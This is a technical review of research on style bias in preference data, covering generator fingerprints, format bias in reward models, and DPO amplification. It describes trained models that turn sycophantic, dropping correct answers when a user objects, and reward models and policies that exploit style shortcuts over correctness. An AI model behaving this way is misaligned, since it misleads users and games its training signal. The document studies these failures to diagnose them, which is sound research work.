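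When a style appears only in the preferred responses or only in the rejected ones, the two responses in each pair differ in both quality and style. A model can then fit the labels equally well by scoring quality, style or a mixture of the two.

Adding variety can fix a shared style, but only if it reaches both the chosen and rejected answers. If all the answers sound alike and a builder brings in a second model only for the chosen ones, style begins to predict the label, which is probably worse than a shared style.

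### How recognizable a model's writing is

This matters because language models differ in how they write. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model to identify which model wrote each one, then tested it on the rest. It was right 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. When the choice was between only two of these models, accuracy ranged from 97.2 to 99.9 percent.

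They then altered the answers to find out where the signal was, and retrained the classifier after each change.

| What the classifier sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full answer | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation by another model | 91.8% |
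| A one-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% |

GPT-4o often uses "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude often begins with "according to the text" or "based on the text". The classifier still works on Chinese translations, which word choice can't explain, so the models must also differ in what they include and how much detail they give. Some of that may be a difference in quality, so how recognizable a model is doesn't measure style alone.

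Instructions did little to hide which model wrote a response. With four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the classifier identified which one wrote a response 96.3 percent of the time. Accuracy fell only to 91.4 percent when Sun and colleagues told the models to write plain text without formatting, and to 93.0 percent when they told them to write a single paragraph of at most 100 words.

Models from one family are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the classifier's accuracy on pairs of models ranged from 63.1 to 85.5 percent. This somewhat eases the concern about delta learning, which takes both generators from one family, although its rejected answers often come from much smaller models than these. Samples from a single model are almost indistinguishable. When Sun and colleagues drew answers from Llama 3.1 with different sampling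 methods, the classifier picked the right one of two methods only 50 to 60 percent of the time. Drawing both the chosen and rejected answers from one model therefore gives them nearly the same style.

A reward model is built much like this classifier, as a language model with a new output layer. If one generator always writes the chosen answer and another always writes the rejected one, identifying the generator and predicting the label are the same task. Training on such pairs can unintentionally produce a classifier that identifies the generator.

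### Style-only accuracy for a fixed pair of generators

Curci and colleagues calculated how well a single style feature predicts the label when one generator always writes the chosen answer and another always writes the rejected one. Let p_c be the probability that the chosen generator's answer has the feature, and p_r the probability that the rejected generator's answer has it. Suppose the chosen generator uses headings in 80 percent of its answers and the rejected one in 30 percent, independently. A guesser picks the answer with headings and tosses a coin if both answers or neither have them.

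| Headings in | Share of pairs | Correct guesses, as a share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen answer only | 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% | 56% |
| The rejected answer only | 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% | 0% |
| Both answers | 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% | 12% |
| Neither answer | 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% | 7% |

The correct guesses add up to 75 percent. In general, the style-only accuracy is

p_c(1 − p_r) + ½[p_c p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r)] = ½ + ½(p_c − p_r).

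If the rejected generator uses the feature more often, the guesser picks the answer without it, so the accuracy in either case is ½ + ½|p_c − p_r|. The proof by Curci and colleagues assumes that the two generators write independently, but the formula holds without that assumption. Suppose some prompts ask for headings, so both answers tend to have them. This creates more ties, but it removes equal numbers of pairs with headings only in the chosen answer and pairs with headings only in the rejected one, so the accuracy stays the same.

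A single stylistic feature that appears in 80 percent of preferred answers and 30 percent of rejected ones predicts the label 75 percent of the time. With five such features, all independent, picking the answer that has more of them is right about 95 percent of the time.

### What the best-fitting reward model learns

The same reasoning extends from single features to whole answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* points out that, with a fixed pair of generators, the reward that best explains the labels is

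log [P(answer | chosen generator) / P(answer | rejected generator)].

This tests which generator wrote an answer. It gives a higher score to answers that are typical of the chosen generator and untypical of the rejected one. Correctness raises the score only because the chosen generator is right more often, and every other difference between the two generators also affects the score.

In the heading example, headings can affect the reward more than correctness does. Suppose the chosen generator is right 90 percent of the time and uses headings 80 percent of the time, while the rejected one is right 60 percent of the time and uses headings 30 percent of the time. Suppose also that headings and correctness are unrelated within each generator's responses. Being right then adds log(0.9/0.6) − log(0.1/0.4), or about 1.8 points, to the reward, and having headings adds log(0.8/0.3) − log(0.2/0.7),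 or about 2.2 points. The reward model would score a wrong answer with headings above a right answer without them, giving the wrong answer a 61 percent chance of winning, even though the chosen answers in the training data were usually correct.

More data makes the gap between the generators easier to learn but doesn't remove this preference, because p_c and p_r depend on the generators and not on how many answers they write. In the heading example, style-only accuracy could range by chance from about 66 to 84 percent in a sample of 100 pairs. With 100,000 pairs, it would be within 0.3 percentage points of 75 percent.

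*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* found this pattern in a more serious habit than using headings, that of dropping a correct answer when the user objects. Of the two models that generated Olmo 3's large-over-small pairs, the larger does this 22.5 times as often as the smaller. Before DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gave in about 12 percent of the time. Training on these pairs raised that rate to 35 percent, while training on the same pairs with the labels reversed lowered it to 0.6 percent. Across 15 datasets from different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two generators' rates explained 76 percent of the variance in the trained model's rate.

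Reading the data would not have revealed this effect. Only 4 percent of the examples in Olmo 3's preference data have more than one turn, and agreement with the user's view was about equally common in chosen answers (5.9 percent) and rejected ones (6.4 percent). Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples didn't help. The effect grew with the number of randomly selected pairs, and at about 75,000 pairs it matched the level in the released post-DPO model.

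The habit shows that a fixed pair of generators can pass on a difference between them that can't be seen in any single pair of answers. It isn't a style feature in the narrow sense, though, and we can't calculate its rate in the trained model from the accuracy formula.

### Opposite habits in different domains

Measuring a feature over a whole dataset can hide a shortcut. Suppose half the prompts are math problems and half are casual chat, and the generators have opposite habits in the two domains.

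| | Chosen answers with headings | Rejected answers with headings | Style-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| Chat | 30% | 80% | 75% |
| Whole dataset | 55% | 55% | 50% |

A reward model can use headings to predict the label even when they seem uninformative over the whole dataset. Its input includes the prompt, so it can easily distinguish a math problem from small talk. It can learn that responses with headings are preferred in math and rejected in chat, a rule that is right 75 percent of the time. Curci and colleagues prove that their formula holds within any well-defined group of prompts, with each generator's rate measured in that group. They expect such gaps to be common because many style features, such as the box that some models put around the final answer to a math problem, are specific to one domain.

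The same argument applies when a builder uses several generators but assigns each domain its own pair. The generator still predicts the label within each domain, even though the generators look diverse across the whole dataset.

### Single pairs compared with a judged pool

To test whether these biases matter in practice, Curci and colleagues took a preference dataset made for OLMo2-1B-SFT, a one-billion-parameter model that had not yet gone through DPO. Several models had written the original answers, and a judge had ranked them. The researchers kept the prompts but replaced the answers with those of two models from one family, always labeling the larger model's answer as chosen. They did this with five pairs of models and trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on each version. The last column shows the change, in points, in its average score on four benchmarks.

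| Generators of the answers | Chosen answer is longer | Median difference in characters | Change after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several models, ranked by a judge | 55.25% | 64 | +4.80 |
| Qwen3, 4B over 0.6B | 81.66% | 510 | +0.46 |
| Qwen3, 32B over 0.6B | 81.49% | 524 | +0.67 |
| Gemma 2, 27B over 9B | 86.96% | 723 | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2, 7B over 1B | 47.72% | 0 | −0.88 |
| OLMo 2, 32B over 1B | 43.84% | −8 | −0.44 |

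The five single pairs lowered the average by 0.14 points, while the original data raised it by 4.80. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did better with the original data than with the pair of small Qwen3 models. That pair made three of them worse. Mistral-7B-Instruct, however, gained more from the Gemma pair (0.80 points) than from the original data (0.52 points).

Length is an obvious shortcut in the Qwen3 and Gemma pairs. In the data from the 4B and 0.6B models, the longer answer is the preferred one about 82 percent of the time. But length can't explain the poor results, because the OLMo 2 pairs have almost no difference in length and OLMo2-1B-SFT did worse with them than with the Qwen3 pairs. Curci and colleagues also used a version of the DPO loss that divides by answer length, which should weaken this shortcut.

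The researchers therefore looked for other style differences in answers to the GSM8K questions, using eleven formatting features such as bold text, bullet points, boxed results and the four hash marks that some models put before a final answer. They used a simple classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones by these features. For an OLMo 2 pair with little difference in length, it reached an AUROC of 83 percent, meaning it scored a randomly drawn chosen answer above a randomly drawn rejected one 83 percent of the time. For another pair, which the researchers picked to show how extreme the bias can be, the AUROC was 100 percent. These results are for one kind of math question, so they don't show how well formatting would separate the answers in a whole dataset.

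The training runs provide further evidence. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy's implicit reward is higher for the chosen answer, differed by about 27 percent between the two kinds of data, with the single pairs higher. Curci and colleagues argue that pairs with the same underlying quality difference should be about equally easy to learn, so the extra accuracy must come from something else. But they didn't check that the quality difference was the same. A judge's labels are also noisy, which limits how well any policy can fit them, while a rule that always prefers the larger model makes no random errors. High reward accuracy together with poor benchmark results suggests that the policy learned something useless, but not necessarily a style.

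Wang and colleagues saw a more extreme version of this when they used GPT-4o's answers as the chosen ones and the trained model's own answers as the rejected ones. A linear classifier separated the two groups almost completely, and the DPO loss fell nearly to zero within the first few steps. Models trained on these pairs were also easier to prompt into giving harmful answers than models trained only on pairs of their own answers.

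They tried to remove the shortcut from a similar dataset, which paired human-preferred answers with the model's own. A model trained on the unchanged data complied with 51 percent of harmful requests. Matching average lengths lowered this to 49 percent, stripping formatting artifacts raised it to 60, and keeping only pairs with equally relevant answers raised it to 53. Each figure is based on 100 requests, so any of these changes could be noise. The result fits the finding that writers remain recognizable without their formatting, but it leaves open whether style was the cause.

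### Why delta learning can still work

These results seem to contradict the success of delta learning, which uses such fixed pairs. Geng and colleagues matched the performance of the judged Tülu 3 data using answers from two small Qwen 2.5 models. Pairs from the same two models also raised the average score of another student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for its original judged data. Lee and colleagues found that pairs from a 7-billion- and a 3-billion-parameter model improved mathematical reasoning about as much as DeepSeek-R1's answers with a check on the final result.

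The same data can contain both style shortcuts and useful lessons. When the pair of generators is fixed, the best-fitting reward includes every difference between them, so the outcome depends on which differences dominate and which of them raise benchmark scores. About a third of the gain that Geng and colleagues achieved with Tülu-3-8B-SFT came from AlpacaEval 2, where the judge may reward style even after the correction for length. Style is unlikely to explain the rest of the gain, which includes a rise from 31.2 to 42.6 on the MATH benchmark. Curci and colleagues used no benchmark like AlpacaEval 2.

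The strength of the rejected generator may also matter. In Curci and colleagues' experiment, the three pairs that made OLMo2-1B-SFT worse all took their rejected answers from a stronger model. OLMo2-1B-SFT solves 52 percent of the GSM8K questions, while the two rejected generators, OLMo2-1B-Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, solve 67 and 80 percent. Geng and colleagues found that training can do harm when both answers are much better than the student's own. This would explain some of the losses even if style played no role, but it wouldn't explain why the Qwen3 pairs helped so much less than the judged data.

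Training settings are another possible reason. Curci and colleagues found that learning rates suited to the original data often caused severe damage with the single pairs, so they also tried much lower ones. They take this sensitivity as further evidence of a problem in the data. With such low rates, some of the reported models may have changed little during training, which would keep both gains and losses small.

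Two models from one family can also differ in more than ability. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on pairs from two models that had learned to use a search engine. The 7-billion-parameter version generated the chosen responses, and the 3-billion version generated the rejected ones. Qwen3-8B's score on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, fell by 1.3 points. The paper suggests that the two generators had learned different things because they were trained on tasks of different difficulty.

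It also compared labels based on model size with known correct answers. Only 18 to 24 percent of the pairs had one right and one wrong answer, and in most of the others both were wrong. When exactly one answer was right, it came from the larger model 85 to 89 percent of the time on agent tasks but only about 66 percent of the time on reasoning questions. When both answers are wrong, the label can only reflect differences in reasoning or style.

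*Olmo 3* used a single pair of models for its reasoning model's data, partly because few open models show their reasoning, so there was no diverse pool to draw from. It also removed chosen answers that mentioned other model developers but left the rejected answers unfiltered, in case their mistakes provided a useful contrast. Filtering only one side creates another small style difference, because the removed phrases can then occur only in rejected answers.

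### Whether a judge removes the bias

Besides having more writers, the original dataset had a judge, which could give the win to either writer, while the single pairs relied on model size. A judge can pick the smaller model's answer when it is better, so some of the 4.80-point gain may come from more accurate labels. Removing style differences from a single-pair dataset and retraining on it would have tested the explanation directly, but Curci and colleagues considered this impractical because the relevant features vary across domains and can't all be listed in advance. Instead they increased the number of generators without adding a judge, which recovered only part of the difference for most models.

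Labels from an AI judge can still depend on which model wrote the response, because the judge may prefer some writers. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), eleven models each wrote a cover letter for the same candidate and job, and AI judges scored the letters. Every judge gave lower scores to letters from models that run on a user's own hardware, and Llama 3.1 8B came last. The gaps shrank when the judges also saw the candidate's CV, but their preference for their own letters then stood out more. Weaker models may simply write worse letters, so the gaps may not all be bias. Either way, in a preference dataset, some writers' responses end up mostly labeled as preferred.

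Human judges can produce the same pattern. In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset in which people watched a video and picked the better of two descriptions of someone's emotions, each written by a different one of seven models. A simple program given only the length of each description and the name of the model that wrote it scored 65.8 in predicting people's choices, on a scale where guessing gives about 50. A fine-tuned language model given the text of the descriptions scored 66.5, and one also given video frames and sound scored 66.8.

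The fine-tuned models weren't told who wrote each description, but a word-count classifier could identify the writer 99.5 percent of the time, so the writer was easy to infer from the text. When people had preferred the description by the usually less popular writer, the fine-tuned models still chose the other one 63 to 80 percent of the time.

In an earlier version of the dataset, which had only two writers, predicting the label from the writer's name alone scored 79.7, compared with 65.5 in the version with seven. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the earlier version kept only pairs on which three people agreed, and those labels are easier to predict. The two writers' descriptions also differed so much in length that only one of the 574 pairs had descriptions within 15 percent of each other's length.

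## What style bias does to reward models and the models they train

A slight preference for a style in the labels can become a near-constant habit in the trained model. If a judge picks the friendlier of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time, a reward model trained on those labels learns to add about 0.4 points for friendliness. Its scores don't vary randomly as the judge's choices do, so it picks the friendlier of two equally good answers every time.

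Training a policy against this reward model strengthens the effect again. The ideal policy weights answers by e^(reward/β). With β at 0.1, a bonus of log 1.5 (the 0.4 points) multiplies the odds of a friendly answer by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A policy that began with 10 percent friendly answers would end with more than 85 percent. DPO has the same ideal policy, so leaving out the reward model doesn't prevent this. Real training stops short of the ideal, and quality also affects the scores, so measuring how much of the effect remains takes experiments.

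### A few hundred biased pairs

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured how format bias in preference data affects a reward model. They took UltraFeedback pairs with a clear difference in score and removed those that contained bold text or lists. Then they added a small number of pairs in which both answers had the same content but only the chosen one had this formatting. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on each version of the data.

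The test of the reward models used formatted answers from seven open models, each paired with a copy that had its bold text or lists removed. There were 200 pairs for bold text and 200 for lists, and an unbiased reward model should score the formatted version higher in about half of each set.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
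| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The base dataset has 71,600 pairs, so 0.70 percent is about 500. The margin of error is about seven points, so the clean reward model's preference for bold text and the small rise at 0.14 percent could be mostly chance. The jump to 88 percent for bold text and the increases for lists are too large to be mostly chance.

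So few pairs can have such an effect because nothing in the rest of the data counteracts them. When neither answer has bold text, any bonus for it cancels out of the loss, so only the added pairs affect the bonus, and they all push it upward. Guessing the label from bold text would always be right for pairs that differ in bold text, but only 50.35 percent of the time over the whole dataset, which makes the bias look harmless.

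The two answers in each added pair differ in nothing else, which is unusual. But FsfairX-Llama-3-8B, a public reward model trained on an ordinary mixture of public datasets with 700,000 pairs, shows a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues counted six features in that mixture and tested the reward model on matched pairs.

| Feature | In preferred answers | In rejected answers | Reward model prefers the version with it |
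|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
| Links | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Openings such as "Sure" | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emojis | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |

The four features that are more common in preferred answers raise the reward model's score, and the two that are more common in rejected answers lower it. In the data, each feature's frequency differs between preferred and rejected answers by only about four percentage points at most.

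These percentages show how consistently a reward model prefers a style, not how strongly. A bonus of 0.01 points would win every comparison between otherwise identical answers but would almost never outweigh a factual error. Measuring strength requires pairs in which style and correctness conflict. *SteerRM* (2026) cites an older benchmark, RM-Bench, on which many reward models scored close to chance when style favored the wrong answer. For those models, the style bonus must have outweighed correctness in about half of these pairs.

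### Where reward models and people disagree

A reward model that prefers lists may have learned that people like lists. To check this, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of reward models and people on the same pairs of responses. The study covered five features: length, structure (mainly lists), technical jargon, vagueness, and sycophancy, here meaning agreement with the user's opinion.

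The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to have more of the feature, and then rewrote that version to have less. The researchers compared the two rewrites and left out the original, so traces of editing were less likely to favor one answer. Three people judged each pair. The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data.

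| Feature | Reward models prefer more of it | People prefer more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

The reward models also chose the vaguer answer in about 61 percent of cases, far more often than people did. Across all five features, the models' choices differed from the choice most people made in 39.4 percent of cases. That rate was above 50 percent for jargon and vagueness and about 15 percent for structure.

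A conflict rate depends partly on how often each side picks the feature. If reward models and people chose jargon independently at the rates in the table, they would disagree on about 49 percent of pairs, so the reward models' choices on jargon matched people's no better than chance. The low conflict rate for structure is also weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because two judges who each independently pick the structured answer 89.5 percent of the time would disagree on only 19 percent of pairs. The reward models share people's general preference for structure, but the test gives little evidence of whether they can identify when people prefer plain prose.

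Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source in 2,500 pairs of the Skywork data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4 percent of the time. The reward models preferred the structured answer 89.5 percent of the time, and such amplification is expected when scores have no randomness. The comparison alone doesn't prove that the data caused the preference, but when the researchers trained the reward models on added counterexamples, the preference for all five features fell.

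The direction of the bias depends on the dataset. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches for surface features that predict labels, examined RewardBench 2, a set of test comparisons for reward models. In one of its six parts, length and formatting mostly predicted that an answer was rejected. A reward model that had learned to favor long, formatted answers would lose points there, even if the same preference helped it elsewhere.

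When used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the more sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people picked it about half the time. Labels from such judges therefore contain a bias toward sycophancy before any reward model is trained on them.

### When a reward model meets unfamiliar styles

If most of a reward model's training pairs share one style, it gets little training in comparing responses in other styles. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests how well reward models handle a range of styles. For each of 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety, a pool of seven language models wrote four answers in different styles. The styles varied in how formal, concise, technical, objective and organized they were, each on a five-step scale. Any two of the four styles had to differ by at least eight steps in total across the five scales.

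Zhou and Li then had a language model write four new prompts, each making a different answer's style the most suitable. For a task about defining armed robbery, a terse, highly formal answer suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. The reward model must score a different answer highest for each prompt. Two paraphrases of every prompt test whether the model's ranking depends on the wording.

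A reward model with a fixed favorite style can't do well on this test. If it ranks the four answers in the same order whatever the prompt asks for, it gets exactly half of the pairwise comparisons right and picks the best answer a quarter of the time. Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and scoring methods, including these:

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four found |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% |
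| Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank the answers | 69.8% | 49.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B reward model | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO, scored by its implicit reward | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Fixed order, whatever the prompt | 50.0% | 25.0% |

Each pair of answers has two prompts, one that suits the first answer and one that suits the second. The best reward model's pairwise accuracy of 70 percent means that it changed its preference correctly between prompts in 40 percent of pairs, after subtracting those where it changed the wrong way. The same figure is 25 percent for the Tülu 3 reward model and 11 percent for the DPO model built on the same base. The DPO model is therefore a poor judge of style, but these results don't measure how well it adapts its own writing.

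The results show that today's reward models generalize poorly across styles, even when the prompt makes clear which style the user wants. They don't show whether a lack of styles in the training data is the cause, because Zhou and Li tested finished models and didn't vary their training data. The models may have seen many styles but few prompts that specified one. Their labels may also have come from judges who all preferred the same styles, in which case adding more styles would only teach the models to rank more styles in a fixed order. Isolating the cause would require training reward models on the same prompts and quality gaps with different numbers of styles. Language models also wrote all the prompts and answers, and Zhou and Li didn't use any of the reward models to train a policy.

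### How selection and training exploit the bias

A biased reward model can change a chatbot's answers without any further training of the chatbot. In best-of-n selection, the chatbot writes n answers and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest. Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reward model they had biased toward bold text and lists. When they increased n from 1 to 256, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8 to 51.9 percent, and the share with lists rose from 57.1 to 64.4 percent. Both shares also rose with the clean reward model, but generally by less.

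Training had a larger effect. The researchers started with a Llama 3 8B model that had learned to follow instructions but rarely used bold text. It wrote five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the biased reward model picked the best and worst for DPO. In offline DPO, the original model wrote all the answers before training began. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds, and the model trained in one round wrote the answers for the next. The researchers also used PPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the reward model scores new answers throughout training.

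| Training | Bold text | Lists | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2 | 30.0 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4 | 31.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1 | 30.7 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8 | 30.6 |

Iterative DPO exploited the bias far more than offline DPO, although both used the same number of reward model scores. This is probably partly because the starting model rarely used bold text. If each answer has a 0.37 percent chance of containing bold text, only 1.8 percent of five-answer sets include a bolded answer for the reward model to score higher. After the first round, the iterative model used bold text about as often as the offline model did at the end of training. At a rate of 4.2 percent per answer, about 19 percent of sets contain bold text, so the next round has many more chances to reinforce it.

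Iterative DPO more than tripled the AlpacaEval 2 score but barely changed math and coding scores. Some of the gain may reflect better answers to everyday requests. But AlpacaEval 2 corrects only for length, so extra formatting may also have raised the score.

Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat these runs with the clean reward model, so the table doesn't show how much of the formatting came from the added pairs. They did make that comparison for offline DPO with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Training with the clean reward model also increased bold text and lists, and training with the one that had added bold pairs increased bold text further. Reward models can increase formatting even when nobody adds biased pairs on purpose. Another team's model, which had the same starting point and went through iterative DPO with a reward model trained on more data, used bold text in 41.5 percent of its answers.

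### When DPO learns the style directly

The bias in Zhang and colleagues' DPO runs came from a reward model's labels. Without a reward model, a model trained with DPO can still learn a style from the preference pairs themselves, as Yamamoto and Kawahara's did when it learned to avoid its own correct answers.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen, using a simplified policy whose preference for an answer depends on a weighted sum of the answer's features. Core features determine which answer is better, while spurious features, such as style, only happen to correlate with the label. In the simpler one, chosen answers have more of a style feature on average, so giving that feature a positive weight helps predict the labels.

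The other way works even if the average difference is zero. Suppose a judge never makes mistakes. In half the pairs, the chosen answer is better by 3 points and one paragraph longer. In the other half, it is better by 1 point and one paragraph shorter. Chosen and rejected answers then have the same average length, and guessing the label from length is right half the time. But if the policy subtracts a point for each extra paragraph, the gaps of 3 and 1 become 2 and 2, and the average loss falls from 0.18 to 0.13. The policy learns to prefer short answers because this lowers the loss on the pairs that quality alone leaves uncertain.

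As with a fixed pair of generators, collecting more pairs doesn't help in either case. Yamamoto and Kawahara acknowledge that their reversed labels cancel only the average difference in style. A dataset that passes a style-only test can therefore still bias a policy, but only if quality and style follow a particular pattern.

Models trained with DPO don't always favor the style that is more common in their data's preferred answers. Zhang and colleagues tested Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, on matched pairs. Bold text was slightly more common in UltraFeedback's preferred answers (3.15 percent) than in its rejected ones (2.62 percent), but Zephyr's implicit reward was higher for the bold version in only 37.5 percent of pairs. The evidence for DPO is less uniform than the evidence for explicit reward models.

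### A habit that no single pair shows

DPO can also pass on habits that have little to do with visible style, such as Olmo 3's tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measures this tendency with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the models in the study answered correctly. After each answer, the user objects in one of eleven ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "I think you are wrong." The measure is the share of answers that the model then changes to a wrong one.

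The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gave in 12 percent of the time before DPO and 32 percent afterwards, and later reinforcement learning barely changed the rate. To find the cause, the researchers trained separate models on the two main parts of the preference data. Training on the judged pairs from many generators raised the rate to 21 percent, while training on the pairs from one large and one small Qwen3 model raised it to 38 percent (35 in the paper's text).

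Each of 15 students was trained on answers from a different pair of teachers, drawn from nine models. The log-ratio of the two teachers' rates of giving in when a user objects explained 76 percent of the variance across the students. That is a close fit for a rough predictor, since the training pairs contain almost no conversations in which a user objects. Six of the 15 pairings show where the predictor works and where it fails.

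| Chosen over rejected teacher | Teachers' rates | Student's rate (12.5% before DPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6% and 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B over 32B | 0.6% and 13.6% | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4% and 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1% and 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3% and 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B over 14B | 6.7% and 5.3% | 6.6% |

In the OLMo 2 family, the smaller model gives in more often, and preferring its answers made the student more sycophantic, so the effect isn't just a result of preferring a larger model. The last two rows don't fit the prediction. Qwen3 14B gives in slightly less often than Qwen3 4B, but preferring its answers doubled the student's rate. Some other difference between the teachers, perhaps related to their size, must also matter.

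The training method also matters. Imitating only the chosen answers raised the rate to 21 percent, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other methods that compare a better answer with a worse one raised it to between 32 and 45 percent. These methods train the model on the difference between the two teachers, which is large when one almost never gives in, even if the other gives in only moderately often.

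The labels themselves don't favor sycophancy. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, that answer was chosen 10.6 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent when the belief was true. Anyone who read these pairs would expect training on them to make a model less sycophantic.

Filtering out individual examples failed too. The researchers removed the 60,000 pairs in which the difference between the two answers, measured inside the model, best matched the change that DPO had caused. In another test, they picked the 25,000 pairs that seemed most likely to teach sycophancy, but with Olmo 3's training settings, these had no more effect than 25,000 random pairs. With random pairs, the rate rose gradually from 14 percent with 10,000 pairs to 33 percent with 100,000. This suggests that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset.

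This goes beyond headings or stock phrases, which an editor can find and remove. Answers to ordinary prompts apparently carry traces of how the teacher that wrote them behaves in other situations, and a student that learns to prefer one teacher's answers picks up some of that behavior. The study doesn't identify those traces. It also didn't remove the visible style differences between the teachers, so those differences may explain part of the effect.

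When the user named a specific wrong answer, the model gave in 97.5 percent of the time even before DPO, so the rate had almost no room to rise. The student trained on reversed labels seldom gave in, but its accuracy on the full set of MMLU questions fell from 56 to 39 percent, partly because many of its answers contained no readable choice, so reversing the labels is not a usable fix. The experiments covered only students with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

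A check on a second model family suggests that the choice of generators affects the rate. Tülu 3's original preference data, which has answers from many models rated by a judge, lowered the rate from 11 to 7 percent. When the researchers kept the prompts but generated the answers with the same two Qwen3 models, the rate rose to 27 percent.

### When style is part of quality

One objection to much of this evidence is that people like some formatting for good reasons, and longer answers often contain more. In about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160, according to Zhang and colleagues. Lists appeared in 39 percent of the preferred answers and 32 percent of the others. A reward model that ignored length and lists would predict these votes less accurately.

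Matched pairs help to separate the two explanations. Chatbot Arena users tended to prefer longer answers, but when Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthened answers without adding content, people preferred the longer version only a third of the time. This suggests that people value the content that usually comes with length. Reward models scored the padded version higher 60 percent of the time, so they had partly learned to reward length itself. They favored structured answers about as often as people did, so the same test showed no similar bias toward structure.

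Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) formalize this distinction in *Reward Bias Substitution*. A feature is spurious if the answer's expected true quality doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the answer's other features are known, and relevant otherwise. They point out that preference data alone can't always show whether a feature is spurious, because a reward based on content and one based on length may explain the same comparisons equally well. Longer answers often contain more useful detail, so the definition may count length as relevant even when part of its effect is a shortcut.

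Separating a legitimate preference from a shortcut therefore takes evidence from outside the original labels.

| Test | Legitimate preference | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Add the feature and keep the content the same | People prefer the new version about as often as the reward model does | The reward model prefers it much more often than people do |
| Change the style that the prompt asks for | The preference changes with the request | The same style keeps winning |
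| Give the feature only to the wrong answer | The right answer still wins | The wrong answer often wins |
| Train a policy on the reward | Answers also improve on tests that ignore style | Only scores from style-sensitive judges improve |

Some cases remain a matter of taste. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two correct calculations of the length of a building's shadow and preferred the more rigorous one. After the researchers added bold text to the other calculation, GPT-4 preferred that one because it was easier to read. Which answer is better may depend on whether the reader is a student in a hurry or a math teacher. The dataset's builder has to decide which reader it is for. If the prompts don't specify the reader, the reward model will learn one reader's taste and apply it to everyone.

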